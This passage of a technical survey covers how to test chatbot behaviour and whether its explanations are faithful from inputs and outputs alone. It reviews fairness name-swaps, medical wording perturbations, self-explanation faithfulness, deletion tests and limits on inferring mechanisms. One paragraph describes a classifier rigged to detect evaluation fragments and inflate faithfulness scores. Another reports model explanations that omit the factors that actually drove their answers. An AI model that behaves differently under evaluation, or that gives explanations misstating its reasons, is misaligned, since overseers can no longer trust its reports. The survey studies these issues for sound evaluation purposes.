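### A later benchmark reverses the ranking

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERTy* that human edits only approximate what would have happened if a concept had been different. They therefore built three datasets from their own causal models. In one, equations determine an invented job applicant's gender, education, work experience and other attributes, and GPT-4o turns these into a personal statement. To change the gender, the program recalculates everything that depends on it, and GPT-4o writes a new statement with the same template and background details.

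Across five models and 3,247 pairs of such texts, rewriting had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method, which used a model fine-tuned on the task. Matching put the effects of two changes in the right order 74% of the time. Rewriting did so 49% of the time, about as often as guessing.

Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which helps on CEBaB but not here. Matching also had an advantage because its candidates came from the same generator as the correct answers. A rewriting model has no access to the equations that determine how an applicant's education changes with gender. An investigator doesn't need those equations to test whether the bot treats two customers differently when only their names differ, so the result matters less for simple swaps than for attributes with many consequences, such as an illness.

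Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o was relatively insensitive to race, gender and age, and attribute this to training meant to reduce bias. Their numbers only partly support this. In predictions of whether a nurse would experience violence at work, changing the nurse's race affected GPT-4o more than any of the other four models. Llama 3.1, the other model that had no training on the task, also responded weakly to several medical symptoms, so a lack of task training may explain some of the difference.

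### User names in ChatGPT

The largest study of this kind, OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), tested whether six of the company's models responded differently to users with different names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of a user's chats. The study used 1.1 million private prompts from paying ChatGPT users, 30 names for the main gender comparison and another 320 for comparisons by race and gender. The researchers changed only the stored name and regenerated only the reply to the first message, so they did not need a simulated user.

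GPT-4o compared pairs of replies to the same prompt, one generated for a woman's name and one for a man's, without being told which was which. It judged whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or neither. The measure is the share of pairs in which the replies actually given matched the stereotype, minus the share in which they were the reverse of it.

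The subtraction removes chance differences. One user asked for "ECE" projects, which ChatGPT interpreted as either education or engineering. If it chose each meaning half the time for everyone, the woman would get education projects and the man engineering projects in a quarter of the pairs, the reverse would happen in another quarter, and the net score would be zero. But the mix of replies differed between the two names the researchers compared, and replacing "5" with "some" in the prompt made the difference disappear. Results from a single prompt can therefore be misleading, which is a good reason to average over many.

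In random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was higher for open-ended requests, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo when users asked for a story. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in reply quality by gender or race.

These results depend on GPT-4o's judgment. On 50 pairs of replies, its ratings of gender stereotypes correlated at 0.86 with average human ratings. In similar tests for race, the correlation was 0.75 for Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. The gender results are therefore much more trustworthy than the results for Hispanic names.

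For GPT-4o mini, stereotype rates across the 66 tasks were about twice as high when the name was in Memory, ChatGPT's store of facts about the user, as when it was in the user's custom instructions. An outsider who tests only one of these locations could underestimate or overestimate the name's effect for many users.

OpenAI's researchers had access that outsiders lack. They compared the models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, and found stereotype rates roughly 3 to 12 times lower afterwards. They published the system messages needed to imitate custom instructions through the developer interface, but outsiders could not exactly reproduce Memory. Outsiders also have to use public collections of prompts.

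Swapping the name leaves the user's own writing unchanged. If women and men phrase their questions differently and ChatGPT responds to the phrasing, this design will not detect it.

### The wording of patient messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, edited health questions in nine ways that were not supposed to affect the medical facts, changing the writing as well as the patient's gender. They then recorded whether the model told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or get further care such as tests. They tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The method needs only text, so an outsider could repeat it on a closed system.

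The questions came from a set of cancer cases and a Reddit forum. The paper reports 225 questions, although the two filtered sets contain 61 and 147 cases, or 208 in total. Each model gave at least three replies per version, for a total of 6,750 replies per model. The table shows seven of the changes. The lengths are for the cancer cases, where the unchanged messages averaged 115. The shifts in advice about managing the problem at home are averages over both sets and all four models.

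| Change | Average length | Shift in home-care advice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 132 | 12.9 |
| Uncertain language | 122 | 9.8 |
| Gender swapped | 112 | 7.8 |
| Gender removed | 110 | 7.4 |
| Typos | 112 | 7.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 112 | 6.8 |
| Extra spaces | 123 | 6.4 |

Gourabathina and colleagues report that the shifts are statistically significant, and that most changes also led the models to recommend less care. But five very different changes had almost the same effect, between 6.4% and 7.8%. Much of the shift may therefore happen because the text was disturbed at all, rather than because of gender or typing errors in particular. That would still be a problem for patients, who can't be expected to write without typos.

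Colourful and uncertain language had larger effects, but those rewrites came from a small Llama model and made the messages longer. A control rewrite of the same length in a neutral tone would help show whether tone caused the larger effects.

With extra spaces added, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. This comparison is less controlled than the gender swap, because the women and men in the data had different medical problems.

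The researchers also tested simulated conversations between patients and models, using about 1,300 cases, seven of the changes and four conversational formats. Accuracy fell in these conversations too, and the gaps between women and men grew.

The studies by OpenAI and by Gourabathina and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for current chatbots. More recent work examines how the test is set up. *Same Facts, Different Updates* describes an experiment in which a model divides medical resources between two patients, then sees the same case with one added sentence, either with or without its earlier answer still in the conversation. The paper concludes that including the earlier answer or leaving it out shapes the model's behaviour. An investigator who wants to measure only the effect of the added sentence should therefore start a new conversation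 for each version.

### Checking a model's own account of its reasons

Researchers can also compare measured effects with a model's own explanation. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the two candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time, although she now had the other candidate's age and skills. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

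To do this systematically, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions in which one concept was removed or replaced. They collected 50 replies to each version, each containing an answer and an explanation, so the method works with text-only access. A concept's effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers with and without the change:

effect = Σ P(*y* | *x*′) × log [ P(*y* | *x*′) / P(*y* | *x*) ]

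The sum runs over the possible answers *y*, and the result is averaged over the altered versions *x*′. The score is zero if the change makes no difference. In the refund example, a fall in the promise rate from 0.90 to 0.10 would score 1.76, and a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 would score 0.02.

GPT-4o also judged how often the explanations implied that each concept had mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the measured effects, so a score of 1 means that the model's explanations cite concepts in proportion to their influence. Each question has few concepts, so the researchers used a statistical model that pools information across questions.

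In one example, a rich man and a low-income man were helping with a bake sale. The rich man was checking the oven, and the low-income man was asking for help with measurements. The question was which man was "generally incompetent".

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect / cited | GPT-4o: effect / cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect / cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 / 100% | 0.03 / 100% | 0.03 / 55% |
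| What they had signed up for | 0.04 / 2% | 0.03 / 0% | 0.03 / 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 2% | 0.64 / 0% | 0.03 / 10% |

GPT-4o nearly always answered that the question could not be settled because the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, it often chose the man asking for help. The actions were just as ambiguous as before, so the references to wealth must have contributed to its caution. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which is plausible, though the experiment doesn't test it.

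No concept had much effect on Claude's answers to this question, yet its faithfulness score was 0.45, with a 90% credible interval from −0.18 to 1.00. When the concepts barely affect the answer, the citations have almost nothing to correlate with, and the score depends heavily on the other questions.

The overall scores were also uncertain, because each dataset had only 30 questions.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
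|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Matton and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 gave more faithful explanations than the two more advanced models, but the intervals overlap too much to establish that. The individual mismatches are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and nearly always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used different checks in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* and found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation.

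If a concept has a large effect on a model's answers but its explanations never mention it, the explanations leave out something that influenced those answers. To show that the model was concealing the influence, we would also need evidence that it represented the influence and withheld it. The explanation may still be right about the last step before the answer. Matton and colleagues had the models reason before answering, so a candidate's gender could have affected which skills GPT-3.5 emphasized, and those skills could then have determined its choice.

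The opposite mismatch, where the explanation cites a concept with no measured effect, is weaker evidence against the explanation. For example, removing one mention of the repeated cancellation has no effect, but the bot would still be right to cite it. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once.

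## How fidelity is tested

Matton and colleagues compared a model's own explanations with the measured effects of edits. Scores from occlusion, Shapley values and surrogates need checking too, because these methods can highlight the wrong sentences. Nobody has a list of the true causes of a chatbot's reply, so most tests of faithfulness are indirect.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The most common tests remove the highlighted text to see whether the output disappears, and keep only the highlighted text to see whether the output survives. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, turned these checks into two scores. If *m*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives its original label for text *x*, and *r* is the highlighted part, then

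comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* ∖ *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

High comprehensiveness means that the model's output depended on the highlighted text. The sufficiency score should be low, which means that the highlighted text alone was enough to produce a similar output. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also report results for random scores, an essential baseline because deleting any half of a text can change a model's output.

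On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random scores. But attention agreed better with the passages that people had marked as evidence (0.417 against LIME's 0.280, where 1 is perfect). Attention therefore looked more plausible but was less faithful as measured by comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

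A chatbot's reply has no fixed label, so the test has to use newly generated text. For a set of highlighted units *S*, the faithfulness gap that Rezaee and colleagues used to evaluate ESCI is

gap(*S*) = *v*(*S*) − *v*(*N* ∖ *S*)

They call the second term comprehensiveness, but it measures how much of the output stays the same when the highlighted units are removed, so a low value is good, the reverse of ERASER's convention. The table shows the formula applied to the refund example and to the example of the customer who mentions the cancelled flight twice.

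| Highlighted units | Promise rate with only these | Promise rate without these | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness and insurance | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Illness, insurance and membership | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Illness | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Membership | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.85 |
| One of two mentions of the cancellation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The illness and the single mention of the cancellation both have a gap of zero, but the illness is necessary for the bot's reply without being sufficient, while the single mention is sufficient without being necessary. Investigators should therefore report both rates, not only the gap. The table also shows that adding the irrelevant membership to an explanation doesn't worsen its score, so the test can only compare explanations of similar length.

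The result also depends on how the investigator measures survival. Besides entailment and embedding similarity, Rezaee and colleagues use a log-likelihood score, which places an altered prompt *x*′ on a scale from the empty prompt (0) to the full prompt (1):

[log P(*y* | *x*′) − log P(*y* | ∅)] / [log P(*y* | *x*) − log P(*y* | ∅)]

For Llama-3.1-8B on WikiBio, simple word matching had a gap of 0.725 by this score and only 0.060 by entailment. The entailment score also has a weakness, because Rezaee and colleagues drop the "neutral" category, so a biography that never mentions a fact still counts as partly entailing or contradicting it. When they removed the sentences their own method had selected, the statement still had an entailment score of 0.512. They attribute such scores to the model's ability to write plausible text from memory, but the missing category could also contribute.

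Different tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that explanations that do best on one removal test can do worst on sufficiency. The removal test measures how little highlighted text the investigator has to remove before the model's decision changes. In the refund example, removing only the mention of illness changes the bot's usual reply, but keeping only that mention does not preserve it.

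### The off-distribution objection

A deletion may lower the promise rate only because the conversation no longer makes sense, as with the dangling "Yes". *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) makes this objection more precise. In a trained model, the deletion certainly caused the change in output, but people who see a highlighted word expect it to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence. The model learned nothing about kinds of input that were absent from its training, so its response to them depends partly on accidents such as its random starting parameters.

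Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from the inputs of BERT and its variant RoBERTa in five ways. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with BERT-style mask tokens or hid them from the model's attention. Deleting the tokens gave accuracy up to 4.7 percentage points lower than the best method. Averaging over plausible replacement words regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points lower, perhaps because the new words added misleading evidence.

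One remedy for the model's unfamiliarity with masked inputs is to train it on randomly masked texts as well as complete ones. This raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on complete inputs by an average of only 0.7 points. Some explanations also scored much worse after retraining. On one dataset, the sufficiency test, which keeps only the selected words, showed the loss of confidence for the best sets found by random search rising from −1.5 to 15.4 points. The good scores before retraining had partly reflected how the model behaved on unfamiliar inputs. An outsider can't retrain a closed chatbot, so this remedy is unavailable for most of the systems discussed here.

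Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* how far such behaviour can distort a score. They gave a classifier a detector that recognized whether an input was complete or a fragment from a faithfulness test. The classifier answered complete inputs normally, but for fragments it returned whatever confidence would improve the score. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, with no change in the classifier's accuracy. Random highlights scored 0.65 with the detector, higher than LIME's 0.38 without it.

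A chatbot could cause a similar distortion without anyone intending it. If the support bot asks the customer to rephrase whenever a message looks incomplete, every deletion will stop it from promising a refund, so even the gold membership will appear necessary.

One partial solution is to remove less text. *F-Fidelity* (2024) describes a method that removes a limited, randomly chosen portion of the highlighted features, which keeps the input closer to the original. In conversations, however, repetition can hide a feature's effect. If the customer has mentioned the cancellation twice, removing one mention at random leaves the promise rate at 0.90, even though the cancellation is the only reason for the promise.

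### Replacing text with natural edits

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replace the highlighted words with fluent text instead of deleting them. Their test works as follows:

1. An attribution method ranks the tokens of a text that a model has classified.
2. The program masks the top 10% of tokens.
3. A second language model, the editor, fills the gaps with text meant to produce the classifier's second-choice label.
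4. If the label doesn't change, the program masks another 10% and tries again, up to 50%.

The fewer tokens the editor has to change, the more faithful the attribution method is supposed to be. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tried this on two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They counted an altered text as off-distribution if it was less likely under the model than 99% of the original sentences. The table shows the results of three attribution methods for the general instruction-tuned version.

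| Replacement for the highlighted tokens | Off-distribution inputs (%) |
|---|---|
| Text from an editor | 1.3–10.9 |
| Nothing (tokens deleted) | 19.9–81.4 |
| Tokens hidden from attention | 62.6–80.9 |
| Mask token | 93.3–98.5 |
| Unknown-word token | 97.3–99.8 |

The mask token was among the best replacements in Hase and colleagues' experiment but is nearly the worst here, probably because BERT was trained to fill in masked words, while Gemma was trained to predict the next token. No replacement is safe for every model. For the version of Gemma trained further on the task, every replacement left at most 2.3% of inputs off-distribution. Deleting whole sentences may disturb a chatbot less than deleting scattered tokens, but this experiment did not test that.

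The attribution methods differed only slightly on this test. For the instruction-tuned model on short film reviews, the editor had to change about 41% of tokens to change the label when using occlusion scores, and 45% when using random scores. On news articles, no method consistently beat random scores. The methods may have been poor, but the test may also be insensitive, because it records texts whose label never changes as if the label had changed after 50% of tokens were edited.

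A fluent edit can also change the output by adding evidence. Suppose a method wrongly highlights the gold membership, and the editor replaces "I'm also a gold member" with "My insurance has expired." The bot withdraws its promise, so the test counts the membership as important. For a conversation, it is better to restrict each replacement to the same kind of fact, such as changing gold membership to silver. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that their editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier, and they tested the procedure only on classification.

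### Deletion methods graded by deletion

The other main objection is that the test is circular. When an explanation consists of one unit *i*, its comprehensiveness is *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* ∖ {*i*}), which is also the unit's occlusion score. So with accurate values, no method can beat occlusion on this test. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues more generally that explanation methods and the metrics used to grade them have the same limitations, since Shapley values also rely on ablation.

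Hase and colleagues' results illustrate the problem. They drew random sets of tokens, measured the sufficiency of each and kept the best. With the same computing budget, this search beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. They consider it acceptable to search for high scores once a model has been trained on masked inputs. That is reasonable if the aim is to find a short text that preserves the output, but a high score doesn't show that the sentences in that text would matter if a customer changed them instead of leaving them out.

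To avoid one form of circularity, Rezaee and colleagues used BERTScore in the text-only version of LIME and kept embedding similarity for grading it. But LIME and the test both deleted whole sentences. A more independent check of a deletion-based method would replace the highlighted facts, for example by changing the customer's answer about insurance from "Yes" to "No".

An investigator who can see only the system's text needs to collect new replies for the test instead of reusing the ones that produced the scores. Even if 20 scores are all independent noise, the highest will be about 1.9 standard errors above zero on average.

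### Tests with planted answers

A test is more convincing when the investigator knows the right answer in advance. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) add an artificial cue to some training texts so that the cue determines the label, train a classifier, and confirm that it relies on the cue. A faithful method should then rank the cue first. In their experiments with BERT and an LSTM, some popular methods did badly even with simple cues, while a gradient method that others had considered too simple worked well for BERT.

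SOCRAT's planted "However" and the malicious instructions used to test TracLLM and ContextCite are both known causes that an explanation method should find. With a closed chatbot, a developer can instead plant a rule in the system prompt, such as giving a full refund to anyone who mentions a blue suitcase. The developer first checks that the bot promises refunds more often when a customer writes "My suitcase is blue", then tests whether the method highlights that sentence.

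The developer should also plant a fact that appears twice and a rule that needs two facts, because a single simple rule would not reveal the weaknesses of occlusion or of keeping one unit at a time. A sentence about a red suitcase can serve as a control that should get a low score.

Small tests of this kind are not very informative. The formula for two proportions given earlier shows that an investigator needs about 200 conversations per method to distinguish a method that finds the planted sentence in 90% of conversations from one that finds it in 80%. Planted rules also tend to be clear and strong, so a method that finds them may still miss the weaker influences behind an ordinary reply.

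### Predicting replies to new conversations

An explanation should help people predict how the system will respond to new inputs. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this counterfactual simulatability. In one example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, so a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation is precise if the model's answers to such new questions match what readers infer from it, and general if it allows predictions about a wide range of questions.

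Chen and colleagues tested models including GPT-4 on factual reasoning and on judging the quality of replies. The models' explanations had low precision, and precision did not correlate with how plausible the explanations seemed. This is another reason not to use people's approval of an explanation to test its faithfulness.

*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that explains text classifiers through conversation. In a user study, people worked out a classifier's hidden prediction from its explanations more reliably after a dialogue than after a single explanation. However, an explanation can reveal the prediction for the text it explains without showing how the classifier treats other texts. Chen and colleagues' test is harder because it uses new inputs.

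For the refund bot, the investigator could give people the explanation and ask them to predict the bot's replies to new versions of the conversation. If all eight combinations of facts are equally common, someone who always guesses "no promise" will be right 71% of the time. Someone who knows the exact rule will be right only 91% of the time, because the bot's replies vary even when the facts are the same. People's accuracy should therefore be judged on a scale from 71% to 91%.

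Yes-or-no predictions can also hide a poor explanation. The linear surrogate described earlier predicts a promise rate of 0.71 with both facts and 0.29 with one, although the true rate with one is 0.10. A person who predicts a promise whenever the surrogate's rate exceeds one half will still reach the full 91%. Asking people to predict rates would expose the error.

A language model can make the predictions more cheaply, but it may have already learned in training how support bots tend to behave. The investigator should therefore compare its predictions with and without the explanation.

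### Agreement between methods

Two methods that highlight the same sentence may seem to confirm each other. Rezaee and colleagues used WikiBio to measure how often one method's top sentence was among those at another's two highest score levels. The table gives both directions because the result depends on which method supplies the top sentence. Attention rollout combines a model's attention weights across its layers, and the version of LIME shown here uses log-probabilities.

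| Pair of methods | Agreement in one direction | Agreement in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and attention rollout | 0.909 | 0.755 |
| Sentence removal and LIME | 0.631 | 0.761 |
| Sentence removal and GradientSHAP | 0.409 | 0.488 |
| Sentence removal and attention rollout | 0.129 | 0.119 |

Sentence removal and attention rollout agree in about 12% of cases, which is about as often as chance would predict. The prompts in these experiments averaged about 15 sentences, so a randomly chosen sentence would be among the top two roughly 13% of the time.

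Explanation methods can agree closely because they share assumptions. Sentence removal and LIME both delete sentences and measure the drop in log-probability, and both attention methods use the same weights. If deletions disrupt the model's predictions, sentence removal and LIME can agree on the wrong sentence.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct. For the repeated cancellation, removing one mention and keeping only one mention give very different scores because they measure different things.

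Ties can also inflate the measure. Word matching scores each sentence only as a match or not, so its two highest score levels include every sentence. This may explain why its agreement with six other methods is a perfect 1.000 in one direction, even though some of those methods hardly agree with one another.

### Two formal limits

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that complete and linear attribution methods, a broad class that includes Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour, even if every measurement is exact. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total change from a baseline (the efficiency axiom), and linear if its scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' individual scores. The proof also assumes that the range of possible models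 is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

The illness and the repeated cancellation show how this can happen. Both sentences have a Shapley value of 0.425, but only removing the illness would stop the promise. Any rule based on the score alone makes the same prediction for both sentences, so it is no better than a guess.

The theorem shows that Shapley values can mislead, but not that they do so in every conversation. An investigator who also knows that no fact appears twice can rule out some of the possibilities. Occlusion is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, and here occlusion answers the question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out about the model, then testing that with repeated queries.

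*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers a company that provides a decision and a local explanation for each input, and an auditor who wants to know whether the explanations are made up. Each explanation is a simple rule that should hold within some region around the input. The auditor collects ordinary inputs with their decisions and explanations, then checks whether each rule matches the decisions for other inputs in its region.

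The number of inputs needed depends on the explanations' locality, meaning the share of all inputs that falls within an explanation's region. Smaller regions require more inputs, and the number can become enormous when inputs have many features. If an explanation of a refund promise covers only one in a million conversations, the auditor would have to collect about a million to expect one other conversation it covers.

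The result assumes that the auditor relies on inputs as they occur and cannot write new ones within the region, so a developer who can send the bot altered conversations avoids this problem. A customer who sees only one reply and the company's explanation of it has almost no way to check whether the explanation is true.

### What a text-only test should report

The following results are invented examples of what an investigator could report after testing explanations of refund promises in 50 conversations, with 20 new replies to each version.

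| Version of the conversation | Average promise rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.88 |
| Only the highlighted sentences | 0.80 |
| Highlighted sentences deleted | 0.15 |
| Highlighted facts replaced by natural alternatives | 0.20 |
| Only randomly chosen sentences, same number | 0.12 |
| Randomly chosen sentences deleted | 0.80 |

The test takes 6,000 replies. Keeping the highlighted sentences preserves most of the promises, but keeping random ones does not. Deletion and replacement give similar results, which makes it less likely that the promise rate fell only because the deletions garbled the conversation. The investigator should report confidence intervals that account for variation between conversations as well as between replies.

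The report should state how the investigator chose the units and replacements, what question the judge used to decide whether a reply counted as a promise, and how often the judge was wrong. It should also give the share of replies that asked the customer to clarify, since a rise after deletion would suggest that the bot was reacting to damaged text. Readers need the model version, settings and dates to know which system the results describe.

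If the explanation is meant to describe a rule, the investigator should also report its accuracy on new conversations, along with the accuracy of a simple guess and the best accuracy possible given the bot's randomness. Results from planted rules should go in a separate table because the investigator had to change the system prompt to get them.

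## What input-output evidence can say about internal mechanisms

An explanation can predict every new reply correctly without showing how the system produces those replies. Input-output evidence can establish that a sentence influences a reply and can rule out some accounts of the mechanism, but it can't narrow the remaining accounts down to one.

### Establishing influence and ruling out mechanisms

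Suppose an investigator sends the refund conversation with and without the statement about insurance, in random order, and the promise rate differs by more than chance would explain. The investigator can then conclude that the statement influenced the system's replies, without relying on any theory of how the system works.

The same data can refute a proposed mechanism, such as one in which the bot treats the illness and the insurance as separate pieces of evidence and adds up their effects. In the refund table, either fact alone raises the promise rate from 0.05 to 0.10. With both facts, adding the effects as probabilities predicts a rate of 0.15, and adding them as log-odds predicts 0.19, but the actual rate is 0.90. If the true rate were 0.19, the chance of 15 or more promises in 20 replies would be less than one in ten million, so a small sample is enough to reject both versions.

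However, the proposer can make the idea fit the table by adding a threshold. Perhaps the bot does add up the evidence but rarely makes the promise until the total is high enough. Many other explanations also fit the table.

### Two programs with the same refund table

Here are two invented programs that produce every row of the refund table.

- Program 1 gives one point for the illness and one for the insurance. It makes the promise with a probability of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.90 when the total is zero, one or two.
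- Program 2 first checks whether the customer is a gold member. For members, it asks about the illness and then the insurance. For everyone else, it asks about the insurance and then the illness. At the end of each path, it looks up the probability for that combination of answers.

Occlusion scores, Shapley values and surrogate coefficients are the same for both programs because all of them are calculated from *v*. The gold membership scores zero in each case. That score correctly measures its influence, but an investigator who concluded that the bot never uses the membership would be wrong about Program 2, which checks it first.

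New kinds of input might show a difference between the programs. If Program 1 gives a point for every mention of an illness, a customer without insurance who mentions pneumonia twice gets two points and a promise rate of 0.90, while Program 2 would still give 0.10. But if Program 1 counts each fact only once, it also gives 0.10, and the programs will behave the same in every conversation about these three facts.

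Even complete knowledge of a system's input-output behaviour can't show which program produces it, because different programs can behave identically on every input. More queries can only rule out programs that behave differently on some input. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns a different problem, in which attribution scores leave out information about behaviour.

### Moore's experiments on sequential machines

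In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a finite-state machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. He proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, another machine would have given the same results, though a further experiment could distinguish the two. One way to construct this second machine is to copy the original, add states that count the inputs, and change the behaviour just after the experiment ended.

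A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a light with two buttons. In an hour of experiments, button 1 always turns the light on and button 0 always turns it off. A machine with two states would produce these results, but so would a larger machine that does something different only after four presses of button 1 in a row, if the experimenter never tried that sequence.

An upper limit on the number of states removes this uncertainty if the experimenter can also reset the machine. If the machine has at most *K* states, fewer than *K* presses are enough to reach any reachable state. The lecture recommends trying every sequence of *K* presses, with a reset before each one. This guarantees a visit to every reachable state, but it doesn't always determine how the machine behaves. The table shows two machines, each with one button and three states.

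| Number of presses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | off | off | on | off | on |
| Machine 2 | off | off | on | off | off |

After the third state, machine 1 returns to its second state and machine 2 returns to its first. The difference appears only at the fourth press. For machines like these, whose output depends only on their current state, trying sequences of up to 2*K* − 2 presses is always enough.

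The number of input sequences a tester has to try can be far too large to be practical. Yannakakis, in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, describes a result of Moore's about machines that work like a combination lock, behaving differently only after one particular sequence of inputs. With *d* possible inputs and *n* states, the tester may have to try all *d*ⁿ⁻¹ combinations. For 20 types of message and ten states, that is 512 billion.

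Checking a proposed state machine takes much less work than discovering an unknown one. If the tester has a complete state diagram, a reliable reset, and a guarantee that the black box has no more states than the diagram, the check takes on the order of *dn*³ inputs, where *d* is the number of possible messages and *n* is the number of states. With 20 messages and 10 states, that is about 20,000 inputs. Each extra state the black box might have multiplies this number by *d*, so allowing for two extra states raises it to about eight million.

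A machine that passes all these tests behaves like the diagram but may work differently inside. The MIT lecture shows a two-state machine and a five-state machine that give identical outputs for every input. An engineer can use either one and has good reason to choose the cheaper, but no test of inputs and outputs can reveal which of the two is inside a sealed box.

A language model has a limit on its number of states, but the limit is too large to be useful in practice. A model that reads up to 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of the maximum length. Random replies add another difficulty. If a machine chooses its moves at random, a tester who repeats the right input sequence often enough will eventually see any forbidden output the machine can produce. But a chatbot can produce almost any reply with some small probability, so the investigator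 has to compare how often replies occur, and a finite sample never shows that two rates are exactly equal.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers have found different mechanisms behind identical answers in real neural networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. They used 59 numbers, which gives 3,481 possible questions. Some networks learned a method called Clock and others learned a method called Pizza, and both methods reached perfect accuracy.

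Both methods place each number *a* on a circle at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/59 and *k* is a whole number. A network can use several circles with different values of *k*. The Clock method adds the angles of the two numbers by multiplying their coordinates:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

The Pizza method instead takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can compute the sum from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values rather than multiplication, so some network designs can implement it more easily.

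For each possible answer *c*, one circle contributes the following score:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the distance from the midpoint to the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall on the centre, so the method can't distinguish the two sums, 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two lie exactly opposite, but some come close. When *k* = 1, the right answer gets a Pizza score of 1 if the two numbers are equal and only 0.03 if they are 29 apart, while its Clock score is 1 in both cases.

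Someone who saw only the networks' answers could ask all 3,481 questions and still not learn which method each network used, but the scores can distinguish the methods. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, and divided this by the variation among all pairs. The result is near 0 if the score depends mainly on the difference and near 1 if the difference is irrelevant. It was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock network.

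An outsider with scoring access could look for the same pattern in the log-probabilities. But if a network gives each of its answers a probability near 1, the log-probabilities are all so close to zero that rounding could hide the pattern.

The outsider would also have to know what to look for. Zhong and colleagues could interpret the pattern because they had opened the networks and worked out the formulas. Only 34% of their trained one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and they left the methods of the others for later study. An investigator who considered only Clock and Pizza would mislabel many of those others. Even the wrong formula can fit fairly well. When the researchers isolated single circles of the Pizza network, the Clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variation in scores, compared with about 99% for the Pizza formula.

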